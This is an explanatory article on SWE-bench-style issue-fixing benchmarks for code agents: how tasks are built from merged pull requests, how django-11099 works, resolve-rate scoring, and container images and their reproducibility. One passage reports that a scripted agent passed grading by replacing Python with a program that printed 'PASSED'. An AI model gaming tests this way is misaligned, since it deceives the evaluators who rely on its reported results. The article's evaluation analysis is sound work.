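# Issue-Fixing Benchmarks for Code Agents: What SWE-bench-Style Tests Need to Run and What They Measure

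## What it takes to test whether an AI agent can fix a bug

An issue-fixing benchmark tests whether an AI system can fix a reported problem in real software. The evaluator gives the system a copy of a code repository (a project's source files, tests and change history) and a report of a problem in it. The system edits the code, and the evaluator then runs the project's tests to see whether the problem is gone. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the format that most of these tests still follow, with 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 99.4% for Claude Opus 5 on 642 broadly similar tasks.

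Such a percentage depends on a separate software environment for each task, a program through which the model acts on the code, a language model trained to use that program, and a second program that runs the tests.

### How a bug gets fixed in an open-source project

Open-source projects publish their code and let anyone report bugs or request features. Each report or request is called an issue. Most projects keep their issues in a public list on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, but some run their own trackers, including Django, a framework for building websites in Python. A short entry on Django's tracker shows the usual course of a bug.

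Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that Django accepted usernames ending in a newline, the invisible character that ends a line of text. Django checks each username against a regular expression, a pattern describing the text it allows. The pattern was `^[\w.@+-]+$`, where `^` matches the start of the name, the brackets list the permitted characters, and `$` matches the end. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a final newline, so these usernames passed the check. Grosse proposed replacing `^` and `$` with `\A` and `\Z`, and called the change trivial.

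The project accepted the report, and another developer, Ryan Schave, worked on it. Developers usually submit a fix as a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. Other people can comment on it, read the changed lines and see the results of automated tests. In this case, a reviewer objected that the tests did not cover a newline at the start of a name. A check showed that `^` already rejects a leading newline in the way Django uses it, so the revised pull request went back to `^` and kept only the change to `\Z`. The project closed the ticket as fixed, and Django's source code now has `^[\w.@+-]+\Z` in both places.

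A test is a small program that runs part of the code and checks the result. For example, one test submits a username ending in a newline and checks that Django rejects it. It fails on the old code and passes on the new code, so it is called a fail-to-pass test. Django's many other tests passed before the change and should still pass after it. These pass-to-pass tests catch bugs that the change introduces.

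A merged fix that comes with tests therefore contains everything a benchmark task needs: a written description of the problem, the code before the fix, a known answer and a way to check other answers. The known answer is called the gold patch. A patch is a file that lists which lines of code to remove and which to add. Jimenez and colleagues made their benchmark by collecting such fixes, including the one for the username bug. That bug is also task django-11099 in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human engineers screened.

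### From single functions to whole repositories

Earlier coding tests required much less. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced the standard one, HumanEval, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They wrote its problems by hand so that the answers would not already be on GitHub. In one problem, the model sees the function name `incr_list`, an instruction to return a list with every element increased by 1, and two examples. One line of Python solves it. A few assertions (statements such as "for this input, the output must be that") check whether the answer is right.

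| | HumanEval | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 164, written by hand | 2,294, from merged pull requests |
| What the model starts from | A function's name and description | An issue (195 words on average) and the whole repository |
| Size of the existing code | None beyond the prompt | 3,010 files and 438,000 lines on average, leaving out tests |
| What it must produce | The body of one function | A patch; the human ones change 32.8 lines in 1.7 files on average |
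| Tests per problem | 7.7 on average | 120.8 on average, 9.1 of them fail-to-pass |

HumanEval no longer separates the leading models, which score 95% or more on it according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming. More importantly, it tests a different kind of work from fixing bugs in a repository. The prompt for `incr_list` contains everything the model needs, while in a repository the model has to find the few relevant lines among hundreds of thousands and change them without breaking code elsewhere that depends on them. This is not always hard, because some reports include much of the answer. The username report identifies the faulty module and nearly spells out the fix, and *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) notes that suggested fixes are common in real bug reports.

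Both kinds of test grade what the code does and ignore how it reads. Chen and colleagues argued that comparing an answer with a reference text cannot work, because so many different programs do the same thing. In the username bug, for example, Grosse's pattern and the merged one differ by a symbol but accept and reject the same names, so a model that copied Grosse's pattern from the issue would produce a correct patch that differs from the gold patch.

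### One evaluation from start to finish

The evaluator first starts the environment. An old version of Django needs the versions of Python and other libraries that it was written for, and these differ between tasks. Evaluators usually handle this with a container image, which is a stored file system with a program and everything it needs. A tool called Docker uses the image to start isolated running copies, called containers. The container for django-11099 holds Django as it was just before the fix. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* describes three layers of images, each built on the one below. The bottom layer has language tools, the middle layer adds the libraries of one project, and the top layer adds the details of one task. Tasks can share the lower layers, but keeping every image on disk still takes about 2,000 gigabytes.

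Next, the model needs the issue and a way to act on it. A language model takes in text and produces text, and cannot open a file by itself. An agent framework, often called a scaffold, sends the model the issue and a description of the available tools, then runs each command the model writes and sends back the output. SWE-agent, a framework built for these tasks, opens a command-line session inside the container and keeps it open until the task ends, so that all the model's actions run there (described in SWE-agent's *Architecture*). The version in EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, offers only one tool, the command line. Whatever the tools, the model has access only to the issue and the unfixed repository, not to the gold patch, the new tests or the lists of tests to pass.

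The agent then searches, edits and runs code. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, had a language model draw up a checklist of what to look for in an attempt at django-11099:

1. Recognise that `$` is at fault.
2. Find the two validators in `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`.
3. Reproduce the bug by showing that Django accepts a name with a newline on the end.
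4. Change both patterns and nothing else in the file.
5. Run the relevant tests.

The benchmark does not score these steps. An agent that skips the third and fifth steps but guesses well gets the same result as a careful one. The difference shows only in the trajectory, the full record of the model's messages, its commands and the environment's output.

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across very large collections of text. The resulting base model is good at continuing a text but not at following instructions. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions, use tools and work over many turns. An agent framework relies on these skills from the first command, so a base model usually fails, however much it knows about code. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) consider SWE-bench hard to use during pretraining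 because it requires a post-trained model, an agent framework and Docker environments.

Developers want a measurement before then because pretraining is very expensive and determines much of what the finished model can do. An early measurement lets them change the training data mix or the model's design while that can still help.

Once the agent has finished, its changes have to be extracted from the container as a patch, which lists the differences between the original repository and the edited one. For the username bug, the patch would remove two lines and add two. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* specifies one record per task, containing the task's name, the model's name and the patch. Its example patch changes one line of SymPy, a mathematics library, so that the code catches one more type of error.

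The evaluation harness is the software that starts a container, tests the patch in it and records the outcome. Jimenez and colleagues' harness resets the repository to its state before the fix, installs the project, adds the test files from the human pull request, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply, the harness tries a simple repair, and if that also fails, the attempt scores zero. Grading is safer in a fresh container. Dan and colleagues examined a harness that graded in the container the agent had just used, and a scripted agent could pass by replacing Python with a program that printed "PASSED".

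Last, the harness compares the test results with the two lists. The task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, and a test missing from the output counts as a failure. A patch that stops the newline but breaks one other listed test therefore scores the same as no patch. The official guide separates unresolved tasks, where the tests ran but did not all pass, from errors, which produced no result because the patch did not apply, the container did not start or the run took too long. The guide also describes a tally of failures that probably came from the machine. These failures stay in the total, so a faulty machine can lower a model's score.

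### Resolve rate and pass@1

The resolve rate is the share of tasks that the agent resolves. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, each resolved task adds 0.2 percentage points.

Models do not produce the same output every time, so a task may succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday. The measure that allows for this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues estimate it by making n attempts at a problem, counting the c that pass, and computing

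1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. The average over all problems is the score.

If 3 out of 10 attempts succeed, pass@1 is c/n, or 30%, while pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The choice of k can greatly change the score. Chen and colleagues' model Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

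Issue-fixing benchmarks mostly report pass@1, which Brand and Denain prefer because someone using a coding tool normally gets one attempt. Evaluators often estimate it from a single run per task. Each task then has either zero or one success, so the estimate equals the resolve rate for that run and can be affected by chance.

### Questions to ask of a score

The usefulness of such a score depends on what it costs, whether a developer can get it during pretraining, which skills it measures, whether someone else would get the same number, and how much of software work it covers.

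Running the agent costs much more than grading its patches. By SWE-bench's own figures, a computer with 16 processor cores can grade SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, in about half an hour. Johnson and Helm say that one attempt at a task uses hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and that a full benchmark run can regularly exceed $2,000. A model still in pretraining is a base model and cannot work through the agent loop, so its developers must either post-train a copy first or break bug fixing into smaller questions that a base model can answer.

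To resolve a task, an agent must search, edit and use some judgement, and a failure does not show which of these skills it lacked. Brand and Denain concluded that SWE-bench Verified mainly tests whether a model can navigate a Python codebase and fix small, well-described problems. They also found that the scaffold affected scores as much as the model did, so scores from different set-ups are hard to compare and even harder to reproduce.

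Coverage may be the biggest gap in these benchmarks. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, treats issue fixing as a family of maintenance tasks that differ in programming language, environment and constraints, but most of these tasks still start from a report that someone else has written. In *SWE-sweep* (2026), agents have to find the bugs as well as fix them, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved 4.7% of them at a cost of about $7,000. Dan and colleagues measured 95.5% for the same model on SWE-Bench Pro V2, where every task comes with written instructions. The two benchmarks use different bugs, so the missing reports may not explain the whole difference. The number of bugs in a repository also seems to matter. On SWE-sweep, the model resolved 14.9% in repositories with fewer than 25 bugs and 2.2% in those with 75 or more.

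## SWE-bench (2023): turning merged bug fixes into a test

Jimenez and colleagues used programs to filter merged fixes and convert them into SWE-bench's tasks. The main manual work was getting old versions of the software running again.

### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

The team started from the 100 Python packages with the most downloads in August 2023, because widely used projects tend to have better documentation and more tests. It found their GitHub repositories and checked that the licences allowed free use. The benchmark draws on 12 repositories, which together had 93,139 pull requests.

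In the second stage, the team filtered these pull requests without running any code. It kept those that the project had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed a test file. To find the issue, a program searched the text for phrases such as "fixes #24". It recognised test files by words such as "test" in their paths. About one in eight pull requests met all three conditions.

The program then split each remaining pull request into a test patch, which held the changes to test files, and a gold patch, which held all other changes. The issue's title and description became the problem statement. Comments from before the first commit (the first saved version of the fix) can contain hints about the solution, so they went into a separate field, which the team did not use in its experiments.

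The third stage was to run the tests, which required a working environment for old code. A separate environment for each task would have been the most reliable choice, but took too much manual work. A single environment per project did not suit older versions. The team settled on one per release, and worked out from each project's installation guides which version of Python, which libraries and which commands it needed. Each candidate then went through these steps:

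1. Reset the repository to its state before the pull request, and install it.
2. Add the test patch, run the test files that it changes, and save the results.
3. Apply the gold patch, run the same test files again, and save the results.

The team dropped a candidate if any step failed, which removed about half of them. It also dropped candidates whose first run produced certain errors about missing names, because these errors suggest that the tests call a function that the gold patch introduces and whose name a model has no way to guess. Some such tasks still passed this check. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a new function, `get_annotation`, that the issue never names.

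Finally, at least one test had to fail in the first run and pass in the second. About 2.5% of the original pull requests passed all three stages.

| Project | Pull requests collected | Merged, with an issue and test changes | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 |
| SymPy | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 |
| Matplotlib (charts) | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 |
| Flask (small websites) | 2,434 | 107 | 11 |
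| All 12 projects | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 |

Django supplies 37% of the tasks, and Django and SymPy together supply more than half. A model's score therefore depends heavily on how well it handles these two projects.

The average task is also larger than the typical one, because a few huge pull requests raise the averages. The largest gold patch changes 5,888 lines.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
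| Length of the issue | 195 words | 140 words |
| Code in the repository, leaving out tests | 438,000 lines | Almost 400,000 lines |
| Lines that the gold patch changes | 32.8 | About 15 |
| Files that the gold patch changes | 1.7 | 1 |
| Fail-to-pass tests | 9.1 | 1 |
| Pass-to-pass tests | About 112 | 51 |

### The scoring rule

The two test runs determine which tests count. For task i, let F_i be the set of fail-to-pass tests and P_i the set of pass-to-pass tests. Tests that failed after the gold patch do not count, since even the reference answer fails them. With the model's patch in place, the task gets a score r_i:

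r_i = 1 if every test in F_i and every test in P_i passes

r_i = 0 otherwise

The resolve rate is the average of r_i over all tasks.

This rule gives no partial credit, but few of the failed patches in the first experiments would have earned any. Jimenez and colleagues examined the patches that applied correctly but did not resolve the task, and found that most did not make any fail-to-pass test pass. Of those, 60% to 70% changed no test results, and the rest broke something that had worked before.

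The harness runs only the test files that the human pull request changed, not the project's whole test suite. A patch can therefore break code that those files don't test and still count as resolved.

### A complete task: django-11099

The username bug is a small task even by SWE-bench's standards. Grosse's report serves as the problem statement, and the gold patch changes the end marker in the first of the two validators like this:

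```diff
 class ASCIIUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

The minus sign marks the line to remove, and the plus sign marks the line to add. A second block makes the same change to `UnicodeUsernameValidator`, which also allows letters from outside the English alphabet. This patch therefore has two such blocks, called hunks, in one file.

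Each validator has one test, with a list of names to accept and a list to reject. In a version of Django's *test_validators.py* from before the fix, the first validator's test checks that it accepts "jean-marc" and rejects "jean marc", which contains a space. The pull request added a name ending in a newline to the list of names to reject in both tests. The old code accepts these names, so it fails both tests. The names to accept also help catch a fix that rejects too much. A pattern that rejected every name would reject the ones ending in a newline, but it would fail the test at "jean-marc".

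The pass-to-pass tests come from the same file and mostly concern passwords. One checks that Django rejects a password of seven characters when the minimum is eight, and another that it rejects "42424242" for containing only digits. Neither uses the username pattern. They would catch a typo that stopped Python from loading the validators, because the test file loads them at the start, but they would probably miss a subtler mistake.

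The task's record lists a third fail-to-pass test, probably by mistake. It checks a help message about passwords that resemble the user's personal information, and the fix does not affect that message. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a fault that may explain the listing. SWE-bench used a small program to extract each test's name and result from the log, and the program misread log entries that spanned more than one line. In another Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. When Yu and colleagues corrected the program, the test lists changed for 164 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite.

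Johnson and Helm describe an attempt at this task in which the agent changed both ends of the pattern, as Grosse had suggested. The agent wrote a short script and confirmed that the validators now rejected a trailing newline, but it did not first show that the old code accepted one. It also left three new test files in the repository. The username tests give the same result for this version of the pattern and the merged one, and the scoring rule does not penalise the leftover files.

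### The first experiments: models without tools

The models that Jimenez and colleagues tested in 2023 could not open files, search the repository or run code. Each model received one long prompt and had to answer with a finished patch. The prompt contained instructions, the issue, some files from the repository and an example of a patch. (The paper suggested interactive agents as a subject for later work.)

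A whole repository was far too long for the prompt, so the team chose files using BM25, a standard keyword search method. BM25 ranks files by how many words they share with the issue, giving more weight to rare words. The team added the highest-ranked files first until the prompt reached a length limit.

For comparison, the team ran a second version in which they gave the model exactly the files that the gold patch edits. They called this the "oracle" setting, since a developer with a new bug report would not know which files these are. In a third version, they cut those files down to the lines that the gold patch changes, with 15 lines on either side.

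| What Claude 2 received with the issue | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Files from keyword search, up to 13,000 tokens | 1.96% |
| Files from keyword search, up to 27,000 tokens | 1.87% |
| Files from keyword search, up to 50,000 tokens | 1.22% |
| The files that the gold patch edits | 4.8% |
| Only the parts of those files around the edited lines | 5.9% |

Claude 2's score more than doubled when it was given the right files, so finding the bug was part of the difficulty. With a 13,000-token limit, keyword search supplied all the files that needed editing in 26% of tasks and none of them in 65%. With a 50,000-token limit, it supplied all of them in 46% of tasks, but Claude 2's score fell. The extra files included more of the right code but also much more irrelevant code, and the team concluded that models had trouble picking out the lines that mattered.

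But repairing the bug was the bigger obstacle. Claude 2 still failed on 94% of the tasks when it had little to read except the faulty code. In the oracle setting, SWE-Llama, a model that the team had trained for this benchmark, failed to fix a bug in Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. Sphinx formatted a section called "Other Parameters" incorrectly when a certain option was on. SWE-Llama edited the right function but made it behave as if the option were always on, so its patch failed a test that turned the option off.

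The comparison does not perfectly separate finding a bug from repairing it. The edited files may not contain everything a developer would need to read to understand the bug. Some failures also had more to do with the format of the answer than with the bug. A patch has to reproduce the surrounding lines accurately, and in the oracle setting Claude 2 produced a patch that applied for only 63% of the tasks. But fewer than 8% of the patches that did apply resolved their task, so format cannot explain most of the failures. Asking Claude 2 for complete rewritten files instead of patches lowered its score from 4.8% to 2.2%.

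The models might have seen some of the fixes in their training data, since all 12 projects are public. To check, the team compared results on pull requests from before 2023 with results on later ones. In the oracle setting, Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the earlier tasks and 4.23% of the later ones, and most of the other models also showed little difference. The team took this as a sign that models were not simply recalling newer versions of the code. This was reasonable evidence about the models of 2023, but not about later ones, some of which OpenAI found could reproduce gold patches from memory.

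### SWE-bench Lite

The full benchmark was unattractive to people building new systems because running all 2,294 tasks took a lot of time and money, and the best system solved only about 45 of them. Jimenez and colleagues therefore made SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks that are easier to understand on their own, with a focus on fixing bugs.

SWE-bench's page on Lite lists the filters. Several limit the size of the fix. The gold patch may edit only one file, may have at most three hunks, and may not create or remove files. Others remove issues that a model could not fully understand from the text, by requiring at least 40 words and excluding images, links to other sites, and references to particular commits or to other issues and pull requests. The team also removed tasks whose tests check error messages, which a correct fix might word differently. It then drew 300 of the remaining tasks,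 plus 23 for use during development. The username bug is one of the 300.

The filters and the early scores suggest that Lite is easier than the full benchmark, although the same page describes it as preserving the full benchmark's range of difficulty. With keyword search, all six models the team tested on both sets scored higher on Lite.

| Model | Full SWE-bench | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | 4.33% |
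| Claude 2 | 1.97% | 3.00% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 1.31% | 2.67% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.17% | 0.33% |

Claude 2's 3% on Lite is only nine tasks, so chance could explain the difference for any one model, but it is less likely to explain the difference for all six. A score on Lite should not be compared directly with a score on the full benchmark.

### Which fixes never become tasks

The full benchmark sets no limit on the size of a fix, but its selection method favours small, well-tested ones. The projects are popular and well maintained, and every fix had to come with a change to the tests. The benchmark therefore leaves out bugs that developers fixed without writing a test, including any that were too awkward to test automatically. The team dropped the test requirement when collecting training data for SWE-Llama to get a much larger set, and gathered 19,000 examples from 37 other projects.

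The requirement for a fail-to-pass test similarly excludes work that reorganises confusing code without changing what it does, because the same tests pass before and after. It also excludes most improvements to documentation. New features can qualify, but the check for missing names removes many that add a function and test it directly. Of the labels that projects attached to SWE-bench issues, 442 mark a bug and 167 mark a new feature or enhancement.

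## Containers: storing and rebuilding hundreds of old software environments

Some of SWE-bench's environments need very old software. One task comes from a 2015 version of Django, and its environment has Python 3.5 and version 10 of pip, the program that installs Python libraries. With the wrong versions, a correct patch may fail for reasons unrelated to the bug.

Jimenez and colleagues first built the environments with conda, a tool that keeps several versions of Python and its libraries side by side on one computer. Conda did not isolate the tasks well enough. According to SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024), results still varied with the computer's platform and the user's own settings, even after the team specified exact versions for more libraries. The team switched to Docker in June 2024, with help from OpenAI. In the new harness, the gold patch, which is the reference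 answer, passes consistently on 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks.

### Building the images in three stages

The harness writes a build recipe, called a Dockerfile, for each image. For the task django-13371, the three stages look like this:

| Stage | What it adds | Number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Ubuntu 22.04 (a version of Linux), common tools and conda | 1 |
| Environment | Python 3.6 and the libraries that this version of Django needs | About 60, of which 12 are for Django |
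| Instance | Django's repository, reset to its state before the fix | 2,294, of which 850 are for Django |

SWE-bench recommends a computer with at least 120 GB of free disk space, 16 GB of memory and 8 processor cores. That is enough disk space if the harness deletes the instance images after use and rebuilds them for the next run. Keeping the images saves time but takes far more space. The times below are for grading finished patches on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite.

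| Images kept between runs | Disk space | Time with 16 cores | Time with 8 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only the base image | About 120 GB during the run | Longer than with the default | Longer than with the default |
| Base and environment (the default) | About 100 GB | 30 minutes | 50 minutes |
| All | About 2,000 GB | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

Tasks running at the same time slow each other down when they compete for the same processor, so SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* suggests running 6 at a time on 8 cores and 12 on 16.

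### Moving shared files into shared layers

An image is a stack of layers. Each Dockerfile instruction that changes files adds a layer, which records the files added, changed or deleted. If two images start with the same layers, Docker stores those layers only once. But a layer holds a full copy of every file it changes, even if only one character is different. Changing an instruction forces Docker to rebuild its layer and every layer above it.

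In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that benchmarks AI models, found that SWE-bench's Dockerfiles wasted much of this potential saving. Its engineer examined django-13371, a task picked at random from the middle of the Django tasks. The top layer, which belongs to that task alone, took up 330 MB, of which 291 MB was the project's Git history, the record of changes to its code. Every Django task had its own copy of much the same history.

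The engineer moved the download of the repository from the instance stage to the environment stage, where many tasks share it. The instance stage then only had to reset the files to the right commit, and the top layer shrank to 40 MB. If all 850 Django tasks were like this one, the effect would be:

850 × 330 MB = 280.5 GB before

850 × 40 MB = 34 GB after

The 12 shared copies add back about 4 GB, so the change saves roughly 240 GB on Django alone. It saves this much because it removes data from up to 850 instance layers and adds it to only 12 environment layers.

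Matplotlib had a similar problem. Some of its tasks need a large set of typesetting programs, which the harness installed separately for each task, even though whether a task needs them depends only on its Matplotlib version. Moving the installation to the environment stage cut one task's top layer from 1,900 MB to 110 MB.

A smaller change, turning off pip's cache, took the engineer a whole day. By default, pip keeps copies of the files it downloads, which are useless inside a finished image. Current documentation says to turn this off by setting `PIP_NO_CACHE_DIR` to 1. That worked on the first few images but crashed others, because the oldest tasks use versions of pip that predate the fix for a bug reported in 2018. In those versions, the value that turns the cache off is 0. Newer versions still accept 0 for compatibility with old scripts, so the engineer used 0 everywhere and explained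 why in a long comment.

Together, the changes shrank the images for the full benchmark from 684 to 67 GiB, and those for SWE-bench Verified from 189 to 30 GiB. (A GiB, or gibibyte, is about 7% larger than a gigabyte.) Epoch AI put the images in a public registry, from which anyone can download them.

### Running 500 tasks in about an hour

With these images, Epoch AI ran all of SWE-bench Verified on one rented machine with 32 cores and 128 GB of memory. For many major models, a run took 62 to 73 minutes, including both the agent's work and the grading. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash took 62 minutes, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 63 and OpenAI's GPT-4o took 70.

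Because many tasks ran at once, the average was about 8 seconds per task. The team behind OpenHands, another agent framework, had reported more than 10 minutes per task on one machine and about 20 seconds with 32 machines. Epoch AI notes that the comparison is unfair because the OpenHands team probably used less powerful machines.

Each run used 100 to 150 million tokens, or 200,000 to 300,000 per task. Most were cached tokens, meaning text that the model had processed earlier in the same conversation. Each run used about 2 million tokens a minute, which was possible only because Epoch AI had unusually high limits on how fast it could send requests to the models.

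The run also stopped each attempt at 300,000 tokens. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now allows 2 million new tokens and 20 million cached ones per attempt, so a run with those settings may take more than an hour. Even with a limit of 1 million tokens, the request limits slowed reasoning models that write a lot of output, so the containers were no longer the bottleneck for those models.

### Storing only what changed

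The 40 MB that remained in the Django layer was mostly duplication. The environment image held the latest version of Django, and resetting it to an older commit rewrote nearly every file. Two tasks from neighbouring weeks therefore each stored almost the whole codebase, though few files differed between them.

LogicStar, a company that builds coding agents, removed this duplication with a method it calls delta layering, described in *How We Made SWE-Bench 50x Smaller* (2025). The company sorted each project's tasks by date and built each image on top of the previous one. Each new layer holds only the files that changed since the last task. Docker allows at most 125 layers in an image, so Django, which has the most tasks, needed two chains of images.

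Git keeps each saved version of a file as a separate object, and a new commit adds only a few objects. To save space, Git bundles thousands of objects into one large compressed file, called a packfile. When Git makes a new packfile to include the latest commits, Docker treats it as a new file of several hundred megabytes, so each layer would have contained the whole history again. LogicStar solved this by giving each task a small packfile with only the objects that the previous task lacked. Git compresses small packfiles less effectively, but the layers stay small.

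Downloading the newest version of each project once and resetting it for every task would have been simpler, but it would have left later commits, including the fix, in the history where an agent could find them.

LogicStar also deleted files left over from the build, such as a 136 MB installer in every image. It then compressed all the layers together, placing neighbouring tasks side by side so that the compression program could find repeated text.

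| SWE-bench Verified images | Original | LogicStar's version |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacked on disk | 240 GiB | 31 GiB |
| Compressed in a registry | 106 GiB | 12.4 GiB |
| Compressed as a single archive | Not made | 5 GiB |

The "50x" in the title compares the unpacked size of the original images with the compressed size of the new ones. On disk, the saving is about eightfold. The archive helps most when someone is setting up a new machine. Docker Hub, which hosts the original images, limits users without an account to 100 downloads every six hours, so fetching 500 images could take 30 hours. LogicStar says downloading and unpacking the archive takes about five minutes.

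Developers who train agents on such tasks need environments on many machines at once, but they can avoid copying whole images to every machine. The training system in *LEGO-RL* (2026) keeps the images in shared storage, and each machine fetches pieces of an image only when a program needs them.

### Why the published sizes disagree

Published sizes for the same images differ widely. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page in the documentation for Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made AI tests, gives about 280 GB for the 500 Verified tasks. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives 605 GB. *SWE Bench Verified (Compressed)*, LogicStar's page with the archive, gives the original size as 206 GiB, which conflicts with LogicStar's own figure elsewhere.

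| Tasks | Published size of the original images | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,129 GiB | Every image in full | Epoch AI |
| All | About 2,000 GB | Not stated | SWE-bench |
| All | 684 GiB | Each shared layer once | Epoch AI |
| Verified | 605 GB | One image per task | Yuan and colleagues |
| Verified | About 280 GB | Storage during the build | Inspect Evals |
| Verified | 240 or 206 GiB | Images unpacked on disk | LogicStar |
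| Verified | 189 GiB | Each shared layer once | Epoch AI |

Most of the disagreement comes from shared layers. Adding up the listed sizes of all the images counts the Ubuntu layer more than two thousand times, although Docker stores it once. Epoch AI could not work out where the official figure of 2,000 GB came from, but by its count the true size was about a third of that. The 605 GB figure probably counts shared layers repeatedly too, because it works out at 1.2 GB per image, close to the average of about 1.5 GB in Epoch AI's total of 3,129 GiB.

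The other figures for Verified are between 189 and about 260 GiB. Differences in image builds or measuring tools may explain the rest of the gap. Both reduced sets take about 30 GiB.

### Rebuilding an image can produce a different one

A Dockerfile does not fully determine the image built from it. For example, the recipe for django-13371 specifies `asgiref >= 3.3.2`, which allows version 3.3.2 of that library or any later one. Pip normally installs the newest allowed version, so the version installed depends on the build date. Epoch AI found that SWE-bench's recipes generally don't specify exact versions.

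A newer version of a library can make a task impossible. When Yuan and colleagues rebuilt the environments, the tests for one task from Astropy, an astronomy library, stopped before they reached the code they were meant to test. The pyparsing library had renamed a function. The old name still worked but produced a warning, which the tests treated as an error, so no patch for the reported bug would have passed.

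Libraries can also disappear from the internet, and then the build fails. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, measured how often both happen in ordinary GitHub projects. They took 5,298 image builds that had succeeded between July and October 2023 and repeated them less than two years later. Only 3,836, or 72%, succeeded again. They could compare the packages in the old and new versions of 1,096 images, and only 70 had exactly the same packages and package versions. In half of the images, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version.

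Malka and colleagues recommend the usual practice of pinning dependencies, which means naming an exact version of each library. But they found that following such advice explained little of the difference between images that could be reproduced and those that could not. One possible reason is that a recipe can pin its own libraries and still start from a base image that changes.

SWE-bench has held up better than these projects, at least in how many of its images still build. In 2025, Epoch AI could build 2,290 of the 2,294 images, including all 500 for Verified. Changes in an image's contents are harder to notice than failed builds, because the build appears to succeed.

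Prebuilt images avoid both problems. An image keeps the library versions from the day it was built, so everyone who downloads it tests patches against the same software. A guide from the cloud company CoreWeave has users download Epoch AI's images instead of building their own. This approach works only as long as someone keeps the images online. Malka and colleagues looked for 3,620 images that projects had published in 2023 and could still download only 1,541.

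A prebuilt image also keeps any faults it was built with. Although all 500 Verified images built, Epoch AI now leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines. Some have tests that need internet access, which Epoch AI blocks to prevent cheating, and others list libraries that do not work with the task's version of the project. AI companies have also left out tasks, testing GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. The effect on scores is probably small. Without the 16 tasks, GPT-5 mini's published score of 59.9% would be 59.8%.

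Newer benchmarks try to catch such faults earlier. *BeyondSWE* (2026), which covers a wider range of coding work, used an AI agent to help build the environments, ran the tests in each image five times, and discarded tasks with inconsistent results.

### SWE-MiniSandbox: isolation without containers

Storage and start-up time matter even more in training than in testing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training process rewards the attempts that pass the tests. Yuan and colleagues had 128 environments open at once for each training step. They reasoned that most Python projects need only the right version of Python and libraries, not a whole file system of their own.

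Their system, SWE-MiniSandbox, prepares each task once and stores the result. It creates a virtual environment, a folder with the libraries for one project, which takes about 100 MB and uses a copy of Python that other tasks share. It then compresses this folder and the repository into archives. To start an attempt, the system:

1. gives the attempt its own mount namespace, a Linux feature that lets a group of programs have their own view of which folders are attached to the system
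2. unpacks the archives into a private folder
3. uses the Linux command `chroot` to make that folder appear to be the top of the file system, so that programs inside cannot reach files outside it
4. opens a command-line session there for the agent.

| | Containers | SWE-MiniSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for SWE-bench Verified | 605 GB | 89 GB |
| Storage for SWE-smith, a set of 50,000 training tasks | 295 GB | 13.5 GB |
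| Average time to prepare an environment | 89 seconds | 24 seconds |

SWE-MiniSandbox saves space on Verified compared with unoptimised images, but LogicStar's containers for the same 500 tasks take 31 GiB, about a third of what SWE-MiniSandbox needs. Its clearer advantages are that it starts faster and works on shared computers where users have no permission to run containers. With 256 environments on one machine, it was slower than containers, averaging 551 seconds per attempt compared with 431. With the same number spread over two machines, it was faster, averaging 259 seconds compared with 416.

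To see whether SWE-MiniSandbox would change the scores, Yuan and colleagues had two models write patches in ordinary containers, then graded the same patches in both the containers and SWE-MiniSandbox. Every patch that passed in the containers also passed in SWE-MiniSandbox, as did 7 more from the weaker model and 11 more from the stronger one. These extra passes came from tasks that the team could not set up properly. They counted nine such tasks as passed regardless of the patch and dropped individual tests from others. They estimate that this could change scores by up to 3 percentage points, enough to reorder two similar models on a leaderboard.

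The system also provides weaker isolation than a container, and Yuan and colleagues advise against using it for code that might be malicious. It works only on Linux.

### SWE-World: predicting what the code would do

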